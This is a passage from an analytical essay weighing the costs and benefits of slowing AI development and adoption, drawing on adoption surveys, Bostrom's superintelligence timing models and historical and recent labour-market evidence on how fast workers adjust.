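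This is wrong because a delay still costs the firms that are ready to use AI. Suppose 100 firms could benefit from AI, and ten of them become ready to use it each year. The existing model saves a firm $10,000 a year, a better one would save it $20,000, and switching is free. If developers release the better model five years late, ten firms lose $10,000 each in the first year, twenty in the second, and so on up to fifty in the fifth. The total loss is $1.5 million. If all 100 firms had been ready at the start, it would have been $5 million. Slow adoption therefore reduces the cost of the delay by 70% in this example.

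Slow adoption keeps the cost of delay low only if firms are held back by their own reorganisation. If they are waiting for a better model, the delay costs much more. Suppose the existing model makes too many mistakes to be useful, so the first ten firms can't start until the better one arrives. Every firm then starts five years late and loses $100,000, for a total of $10 million.

Firms can also skip versions, as some countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. A firm that starts late can adopt the newest model without spending money adapting to older ones, so each model does not need its own five to ten years.

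Slow adoption also reduces the *benefit* of delay. If firms take years to replace workers, the job losses will be spread over years too. The 2023 argument holds only if the harms arrive faster than the benefits. That is plausible for fraud, since criminals don't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators, but less so for layoffs that depend on a firm reorganising first.

### How much organisations use AI

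The share of organisations that use AI depends heavily on what counts as use. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use it in any business function, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest result. Gallup asks employees about their own use. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cover its polling. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people about their organisations. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the survey's sample, and *L'investissement IA grimpe, l'impact sur les profits fait du surplace, selon McKinsey* (Bada, 2026) reports AI's effect on profits.

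| Survey | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US establishments that use AI in any business function | Reported December 2026 | 25.0% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | July–September 2026 | 53% |
| Gallup and partners | US employees who use AI at least weekly | Reported October 2026 | 28% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work daily | July–September 2026 | 16% |
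| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| McKinsey | Respondents who report an effect on profits | May–June 2026 | 37% |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms had 32% of employees. McKinsey's figure is high partly because its sample over-represents large companies. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

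Figures from before and after November 2025 are not comparable, because until then the Census survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which uses the new question, put AI use at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The latest figure is therefore at least five percentage points higher.

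The gap between how widely organisations use AI and how often it affects their profits supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation used AI regularly, but the share who saw any effect on profits was almost the same as in 2025. According to Kemp, frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in how much they collaborate. Individual tasks have changed more than the way people work together, much as factories got electricity before their owners rebuilt them.

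### Signs that change is speeding up

AI spending and use have both grown faster than predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The Census Bureau's latest result was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

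The supply of AI work is growing faster still. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November by the research group Epoch AI. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Together, those agents could easily work more hours than all US office and professional workers.

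Revenue is better evidence of rapid adoption than capacity, because customers have paid. But a firm can buy AI long before it reorganises around it, and Todd agrees that there has been no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Capacity only shows what AI could do if organisations had work ready for it. But the companies that bought the chips have a strong reason to cut prices until somebody uses the chips. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that prices for a given level of AI performance are already falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology.

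Large companies are also taking up agents quickly. McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Some of the large companies had probably been waiting for products good enough to use, and slowing development does the most harm when companies are waiting for this reason.

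### How slow averages can hide fast change

Average use of AI can rise slowly even while a few occupations change drastically. Suppose AI does 10% of the work in every occupation. Over two years, its share rises to 90% in one occupation that employs 2% of the workforce, and to 12% in all the others. The average rises to 13.6%. If the one occupation had changed no faster than the rest, the average would have been 12%. A difference of 1.6 points over two years would be easy to miss in a national survey, even though AI would have taken over most of the work of one worker in fifty.

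Something like this may be happening in software. Lichtenberg reports that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all establishments. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace cannot last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. Few employers resemble OpenAI, but Narayanan also thinks software engineers and AI researchers are having to adapt first.

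Programming lacks many of the usual limits on how quickly AI can change a job. Its product is already digital, automated tests catch many mistakes, and most programmers need no licence. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This suggests that bookkeeping could change quickly, because a computer can check whether accounts balance, while advising a family business on whether to sell would change more slowly. An accountant's chance of finding new work depends on what happens in accounting and closely related jobs, so national averages are a poor guide to whether a slowdown would help.

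### Whether agents remove the human delays

Electricity spread slowly partly because factory owners had to redesign the work around it. But an AI agent that can read emails, use a firm's existing software and ask colleagues questions might fit into the organisation as it is. It could also help with any reorganisation that is still needed, by moving records and writing down procedures.

Suppose automating a firm's accounts takes 36 months: 12 to move the records and redesign the work, 6 to train staff, 12 to run the old and new systems side by side for a full financial year, and 6 to get approval from auditors and regulators. If agents cut each of the first two steps to one month, the total would fall to 20 months, but people would still decide how long the last two steps take. More capable agents could save at most another two months, unless the firm and its regulators agreed to change those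 last two steps.

Some of the delay comes from disagreement about what an organisation should do and who should answer for it, which better software does not settle. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

Good alignment would weaken one of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. If AI reliably did what its operators intended, firms would have less commercial reason to pay supervisors. The law might still require a person to sign a company's accounts, but one person could sign for many more clients.

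Competition can also bring change even when existing organisations adopt AI slowly. A new accounting firm has no old systems to replace or staff to retrain, so it could use agents from its first day and take clients from firms that were still reorganising. Customers can also do the work themselves. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with AI. A software company whose customers do this loses business even if it is slow to adopt AI itself, and an accounting firm would too if its clients started keeping their own books.

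## What delay costs the people who wait

A slowdown that worked would leave some people without AI for longer. If the AI would have done their bookkeeping, they would lose money. If it would have helped to cure cancer, some of them would die before the cure arrived. Critics who make this point reject premise 4, that slowing does more good than harm.

*The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, notes that about 150,000 people die every day and that five million families bury a child under five every year. It argues that AI could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of top biomedical researchers to the tens of thousands the world has now. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI. The essay's author has grandparents in their nineties but still wants AI development to slow down, because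 the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seems too high. If AI were well aligned, much of that reason for slowing down would disappear, but people would still die during the delay.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. With it, the patient might die on the operating table but could also gain many healthy years. Bostrom objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence.

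Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below 97%. The general condition is:

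x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀)

- m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. At a constant death rate *m*, people live another 1/*m* years on average, so here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400.
- q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The 97% figure assumes they are equal.

If life became twice as good, the risk limit would rise to 98.6%. If medicine added only 20 years, it would fall to 33%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the 1,400-year figure was somewhat arbitrary and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise at that level of risk.

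### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient can also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. If P is the current risk, another year's wait increases life expectancy when:

yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The first term on the right is the share of people who die that year and would otherwise have benefited. The second is a small credit for the extra year of ordinary life that people get while they wait. The table shows some of the optimal waits under this model.

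| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | 1% risk at the start | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | none | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | none | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A low initial risk favours launching almost at once because there is little risk to remove. If the risk is 1%, removing all of it saves one person in 100 on average, but about one in 40 would die during a year's wait. When the risk is higher, the longest waits are justified if safety research makes slow but useful progress. Shorter waits are better if progress is very fast, because the risk is soon removed, or very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

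Bostrom also tries other assumptions for the case where the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best. If people also value each extra year less the longer they live, the best wait is 1.1 years.

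### The same reasoning applied to adaptation

The risk in Bostrom's models is that misaligned superintelligence kills everyone. If AI is well aligned, that risk is zero, and so is the optimal delay in the models. Anyone who wants to wait then has to identify some other risk that waiting would reduce.

Suppose a hasty transition has a chance *r* of leaving things permanently bad, for example because a small group seizes power, and count that outcome as no better than death. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile only if it lowers *r* by more than about (1 − *r*) times the yearly death rate. Bostrom does not make this calculation, but it follows the same logic as his argument.

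If *r* is 10%, an immediate launch benefits 900 out of 1,000 people on average. At Bostrom's death rate of one in 40, 25 of the 1,000 die during a year's wait. A launch after that year benefits 900 of the remaining 975 on average only if *r* has fallen to about 7.7%, a drop of 2.3 percentage points.

At today's actual death rate, the required drop is much smaller. A toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion, so *r* would have to fall by only about 0.7 points. The rate in Bostrom's model is higher because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, and a chance of one in 40 leaves people an average of 40 years to live. In reality, few people die young and the rate climbs steeply with age. The actual rate is the better guide to a delay of a year or two, but it would be too low over several decades because the people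 now alive would grow old.

This difference greatly changes Bostrom's results. At a constant death rate of 0.76%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less if we allow for ageing.

The calculation also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If *r* starts at 10%, then at Bostrom's rate a delay of more than about four years does more harm than good, even if it removes the whole risk. At today's rate, the limit is about 14 years. A ten-year delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers *r* from 10% to below 3%. The calculation also assumes that the delay ends on time. Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire, for example by becoming permanent, though Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent pause is unlikely.

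A less severe outcome would justify less delay. If the bad transition took away a fifth of the value of people's future lives, a year's delay would have to lower *r* by about 3.7 points to be justified at today's death rate. The earlier calculation about permanent losses gave a threshold of only one point because it included the benefits people miss during the year but left out the deaths.

Nobody knows whether a year of adaptation would reduce *r* by 0.7 points, by 3.7 points or not at all. Gan finds the same problem with slowing AI for safety, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. It would be even harder to measure how much a year of parliamentary work lowers the chance of a coup.

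None of this applies to a temporary harm such as unemployment, because a worker who loses a year's pay still has the rest of a long life ahead. Here we have to compare the harm directly with the deaths the delay causes. Suppose a delay spares a million people a year of unemployment each, and that such a year is a quarter worse than a year in work. The delay then saves the equivalent of 250,000 years of life. If each person who dies waiting would have gained 20 years, the delay is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 12,500 deaths. If each would have gained 1,400 years, the limit is about 180 deaths. The case for delaying AI to protect jobs therefore depends heavily on how many years of life the medicine would add.

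### What the models leave out

Bostrom's models count only people who are already alive. His earlier work gave great weight to future generations and showed that even very long delays could be best if they made a permanent catastrophe less likely. Future people would live with the results of a bad transition but would not die during the delay, so counting them strengthens the case for reducing *r*. It matters much less to the case for preventing a temporary rise in unemployment.

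One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how launch dates would change if people were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Where Bostrom's model recommends waiting eight months, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,000 years instead of 1,120. Every launch in Bostrom's basic timing model would happen at least four years later.

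In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that the models mostly measure people's well-being and ignore what they want. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the chance to live to 1,000. In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit adds that people also want happy lives for their children and a world they can understand. Good alignment does not guarantee such a world, and some people might accept a slower transition to have one.

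Bostrom replies that the models examine one part of a complicated moral question and do not represent his overall view. Concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. AI might also help people understand the world, which is already full of devices and institutions that most of them cannot explain. That is a good reply to someone who wants better explanations, but a weaker one to someone who wants familiar work and neighbours to stay as they are.

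Häggström also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence. Bostrom answers that analysing the options can be useful whoever decides. But a delay also affects people without their consent, and the sickest may die before anyone holds a vote.

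### How soon the cures would arrive

In the models, mortality drops as soon as superintelligence is launched. But Bostrom expects clinical trials and distribution to slow the benefits of AI that falls just short of superintelligence, and one commenter on *the costs of caution* points out that the same steps slowed covid vaccines.

Slow trials do not necessarily reduce the harm done by delaying AI. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and finds a cure at once, and doctors take seven years to test it. Patients get the cure in 2037. If AI arrives in 2031, they get it in 2038, and people who could have been cured die in the intervening year. Without the trials, the delay would cause the same number of deaths, but between 2030 and 2031.

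If the shortage is in trials, a one-year delay to AI might cause few deaths. When researchers can test 100 drugs a year and 500 are already waiting, another thousand candidates will not help much for the first five years, unless they are good enough to be tested first. Expanding the trials would then save more lives than avoiding the delay.

### Whether a slowdown could spare medicine

Much of the objection would disappear if a government could slow the AI that replaces accountants without slowing the AI used to search for cures. Whether that is possible depends on which process the government slows.

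Policies that slow adoption can fairly easily spare medical research. A tax on replacing accountants, or a rule that a person must sign every set of accounts, does not stop a laboratory from using the same AI model to design drugs. Separating the two would be harder within medicine. An AI system that reads scans might replace radiologists and also find tumours earlier, so a tax on replacing labour would need an exemption for it. A hospital might also spend the savings from automated billing on nurses, so a tax that discouraged this automation could lead to more deaths even though it applied only to office work.

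Slowing deployment is harder but still possible. A developer could give a new general-purpose model to approved research institutes a year before selling it to accounting firms. The government would have to decide which institutes qualified, and those institutes would have a strong incentive to use the model for other work too.

Slowing the development of general-purpose models would affect both uses. Some commenters on *the costs of caution* argue that medical AI is different enough from language models that its development could continue without them. One concedes that a language model might automate medical research, so slowing such models could delay cures. Another warns that an AI system as good at designing viruses as GPT-4 was at language could threaten civilisation. That danger would remain even if the system obeyed its operators, so medical AI might need its own restrictions.

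Even a narrow slowdown would probably affect medicine somewhat, though much less than a general halt would. Bostrom expects that laws making it harder to lay off workers would slow AI progress a little, whatever their purpose. An accounting firm that cannot replace staff with AI will buy less of it, which leaves developers with less money for the next model.

Specialised medical AI could also reduce the harm from delaying more general systems. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence and be less likely to die in that time than they would be in ten years at current death rates. Someone who wants society to have more time therefore has a good reason to speed up medical research.

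### Who gains from speed

Waiting is much more dangerous for some people than for others. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying within a year, a 30-year-old has a 0.1% chance, and *r* is again 10%. For the 80-year-old, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it lowers *r* by at least about 5.7 percentage points. This is slightly more than the approximate rule gives, because the rule is less accurate at high death rates. For the 30-year-old, 0.09 points is enough. The two could therefore disagree about almost any delay, even if both are right about their own interests.

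Bostrom argues that this disagreement should often be settled in favour of speed, because many moral views give extra weight to people who are badly off. The old and the sick may not live to see a safer launch. Poor people have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain from abundance. They also have fewer years left on average, because people in poor countries are younger, but not by enough to offset their shorter life expectancy.

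The argument reverses if a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. The young would then have the stronger claim, and they have time to wait. Bostrom rejects this view and suggests that old age seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which better medicine could relieve. Even now, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health.

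The poor benefit only if the treatments reach them. One commenter on *the costs of caution* points out that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases, but patients often cannot afford them. Average life expectancy can hide this problem. If 3,000 billionaires each gained 1,360 years of life and nobody else gained anything, the world average would still rise by about four hours.

Giving priority to the badly off can also support delay. A low-paid 45-year-old clerk who loses a job to AI and cannot find another becomes badly off. If the clerk is healthy, the new medicine may be of little use for decades, while the loss of income starts immediately. Someone who gives priority to the worst off therefore has to weigh this clerk against a cancer patient of the same age, who usually has more to lose.

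But a government can compensate the clerk later for income lost during a fast transition, while it can do nothing for a patient who died during a slow one. Where AI would save many lives, this is a strong reason to choose speed and compensate the workers, provided the money reaches them. The same reason doesn't apply to the accounting system, which would save few lives, if any, and could put the clerk out of work just as quickly.

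## How fast labour markets have adjusted

Compensation works best if displaced workers lose a few years' pay and then recover. It works less well if a sudden shock leaves them worse off for the rest of their careers when a slower change would not have. To test whether speed does lasting harm, economists would need to compare two similar towns that lost the same number of jobs, one over two years and the other over twenty. They have mostly had to study shocks that happened at a single speed, so it is hard to tell whether the harm came from the speed of the change or its size.

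### British wages during industrialisation

Britain between 1780 and 1840 is the best-known case of workers waiting decades to benefit from new technology. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. *Engels' Pause* (2009) calculates that output per worker rose by 46% over those 60 years, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. People who started work in the 1780s could have spent their whole careers in an industrialising economy with little improvement in pay.

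Other historians think the pause was shorter or milder. Gregory Clark (2005), using a different estimate of the cost of living, finds that real wages grew considerably faster. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, argue that the usual figures, which are based on daily pay, underestimate how many days a year people worked during industrialisation, and therefore their annual earnings. This only partly answers Allen, because a family that earns more by working more days has not had a pay rise in the usual sense.

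Whoever is right about wages, the period is poor evidence about how the speed of technological change affects workers. Output per worker grew by only about 0.6% a year, which is slow by modern standards. England's population also roughly doubled, and Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815. Either could have held wages down regardless of technology. Allen's explanation is that industry needed a great deal of new capital, so profits rose first and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated. If he is right, workers can miss out on the gains from technology for decades even when the change is gradual.

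### The China shock

Imports from China into the United States grew quickly in the 1990s, and faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the effects on 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. To measure exposure, they assigned an area with 2% of the country's furniture workers 2% of the growth in furniture imports from China, did the same for every other industry, and divided the total by the number of local workers. Because changes in American demand could also affect imports, they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part caused by changes in China. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points.

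Individual workers lost income for years. Lehr and Restrepo cite a later study by the same three economists and Jae Song, which found that the average worker in an exposed industry lost the equivalent of six months' pay between 1992 and 2007, compared with unexposed workers. Lehr and Restrepo put the loss at about 7% of a year's income for each additional percentage point of import competition.

Follow-up studies show that places recovered before people did. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that imports had stopped growing quickly by about 2010, but exposed places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019 than they would have had without the shock. *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, tracked workers as well as places. The number of jobs in exposed places more than recovered after 2010,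 mainly because new workers, many of them too young to work when the shock began, took jobs in services such as health care, education and retail. Factory workers changing careers contributed little to the recovery.

The places most exposed to imports lost more jobs than others over the same years, so the shock there was both bigger and faster. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of speed from the effect of size in this evidence, and nobody knows how those places would have fared if the same imports had arrived over 40 years.

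Slower change has sometimes done harm too. Lehr and Restrepo cite work by Guido Matias Cortes on Americans who held routine jobs in 1985. By 2007, their wages had fallen by 16% relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. Automation caused this decline over two decades, which is not very long when so few of the affected workers move to other work each year.

### Telephone operators

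In the early 20th century, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network, one city after another. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the differences in timing between cities to study how this affected the women.

Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs in a city, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came before them. More of them became secretaries and typists or worked in restaurants and other services. But ten years later, women who had already been operators when automation came were more likely than operators in other cities to have a lower-paid occupation or no job.

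The country made the transition gradually, but each city switched suddenly, and machines could replace operators from one day to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. They can't show whether a slower switch would have been better, because no city switched slowly enough to test it. But their findings do support the retirement arithmetic in the accounting example. Women entering the workforce adapted well while existing workers did not, so a phase-in that let existing workers keep their jobs until they chose to leave would have avoided most of the harm.

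### Losing a job when many others are looking

Recessions provide more direct evidence, because many people lose their jobs at the same time. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed the earnings of American men who had lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next two decades, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

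This is the best support for premise 1, that fast change causes harm that slower change would avoid. If layoffs all come at once, each one may do about twice as much damage. But employers also create fewer jobs in a recession, so the men were competing with more people for fewer openings. AI could increase the number of people looking for work while the rest of the economy was still hiring, so the extra damage would probably be smaller.

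It might also cause both problems together, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 14.5 million Americans. About 2.5 million a year already lose their jobs for other reasons. If AI displaced the 14.5 million evenly over ten years, the yearly number would rise by about 60%. If companies waited for a recession and made these layoffs over two years, it would almost quadruple, even before counting the recession's other job losses.

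### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

So far there has been no such wave. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly one in 40 of the jobs lost through displacement in a typical recent month. The monthly number is also erratic. Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and had fallen to 1,265 by October.

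These figures could be too low, because they miss companies that stop hiring without announcing layoffs. They could also be too high, because blaming job cuts on AI makes a company look better than blaming weak sales. Goldman's own model, which does not rely on what companies say, estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects.

AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the usual trend. But this work ends when the buildings are finished, and a graphic designer or customer service agent who loses a job to AI can't easily become an electrician.

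*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. In such a market, a new technology can reduce employment without many people losing their jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that its effects may appear as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

### Fewer jobs for young people

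The strongest evidence of slower hiring comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five ranked groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable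 gap.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022. The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed in either case.

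This is close to how a gradual adjustment is supposed to work. Existing accountants keep their jobs while fewer juniors join the profession. This does little harm if the would-be juniors find equally good work elsewhere, as many young women did when telephone operator jobs disappeared. By June 2026, growth in less exposed jobs had made up for most of the decline. Total employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP data was still 1.9% lower than in November 2022, although employment had grown in every older age group.

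Unemployment figures may not capture all of the fall in young people's employment. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed analysis, found that the decline came mainly from fewer people moving directly into work from outside the labour force. Students, for example, don't count as unemployed until they start looking for a job.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for their first job after college. Unemployment in this group had not risen significantly, either compared with previous summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate,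 but this broader measure had not risen significantly either. Fairlie and Wu excluded anyone enrolled in education, so their figures would miss graduates who could not find work and began a master's degree.

### Danish firms that use AI and firms that do not

Exposure measures show which jobs AI could affect. To study actual use, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The latest survey, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They then compared workers who had started using chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after the tools arrived.

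They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, even among people who used chatbots every day, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

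Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too, but it fell as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at those that did not. The simplest explanation is that something other than AI caused the decline.

This conclusion may not hold today, because the Danish records stop in December 2024, before most companies had AI agents. Comparing users with non-users also misses anything that affects both. If clients start doing their own bookkeeping with AI, accounting firms that have never used it will also hire fewer juniors. The comparison would show no effect, even if AI had caused the whole decline in hiring.

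### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate total employment from the hiring of young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022. A 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs is at most about 1% of the whole workforce, which is easy to miss in a national total. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Bharat Chandar, one of the three economists behind the ADP study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations when he used the household survey instead.

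The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, also looks at the whole workforce. It measures how much the mix of occupations has changed since November 2022 by the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. In an October 2025 analysis, Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that this share was only about one percentage point higher than after a similar period in the early years of the internet, and that the mix had started to shift before ChatGPT came out. This measure is useful for directly comparing the speed of different technological changes, but even if AI had caused the entire shortfall among young workers, the result would have changed by only about one percentage point.

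It is harder to tell how much of the decline among young workers AI has caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made training beginners less attractive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much further employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

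| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more. After all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear whether adjusting for education is right. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimates would be better. But language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, which would favour the larger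 estimates.

The size of the gap also depends on the data used. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP records and only 2.2 points in a large national survey. ADP's clients include few very small firms, and its sample has a larger share of people in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and comes partly from revisions to the survey's weights.

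Official employment records give a result between the two. Tucker, in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries in each state and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters where exposure was highest. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to interest-rate policy, which leaves most of it unexplained. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, which is odd because few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then. Some employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or another cause may have coincided with the release.

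The pandemic also makes the starting point misleading. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a reversal, because the decline continued for more than three years after relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level.

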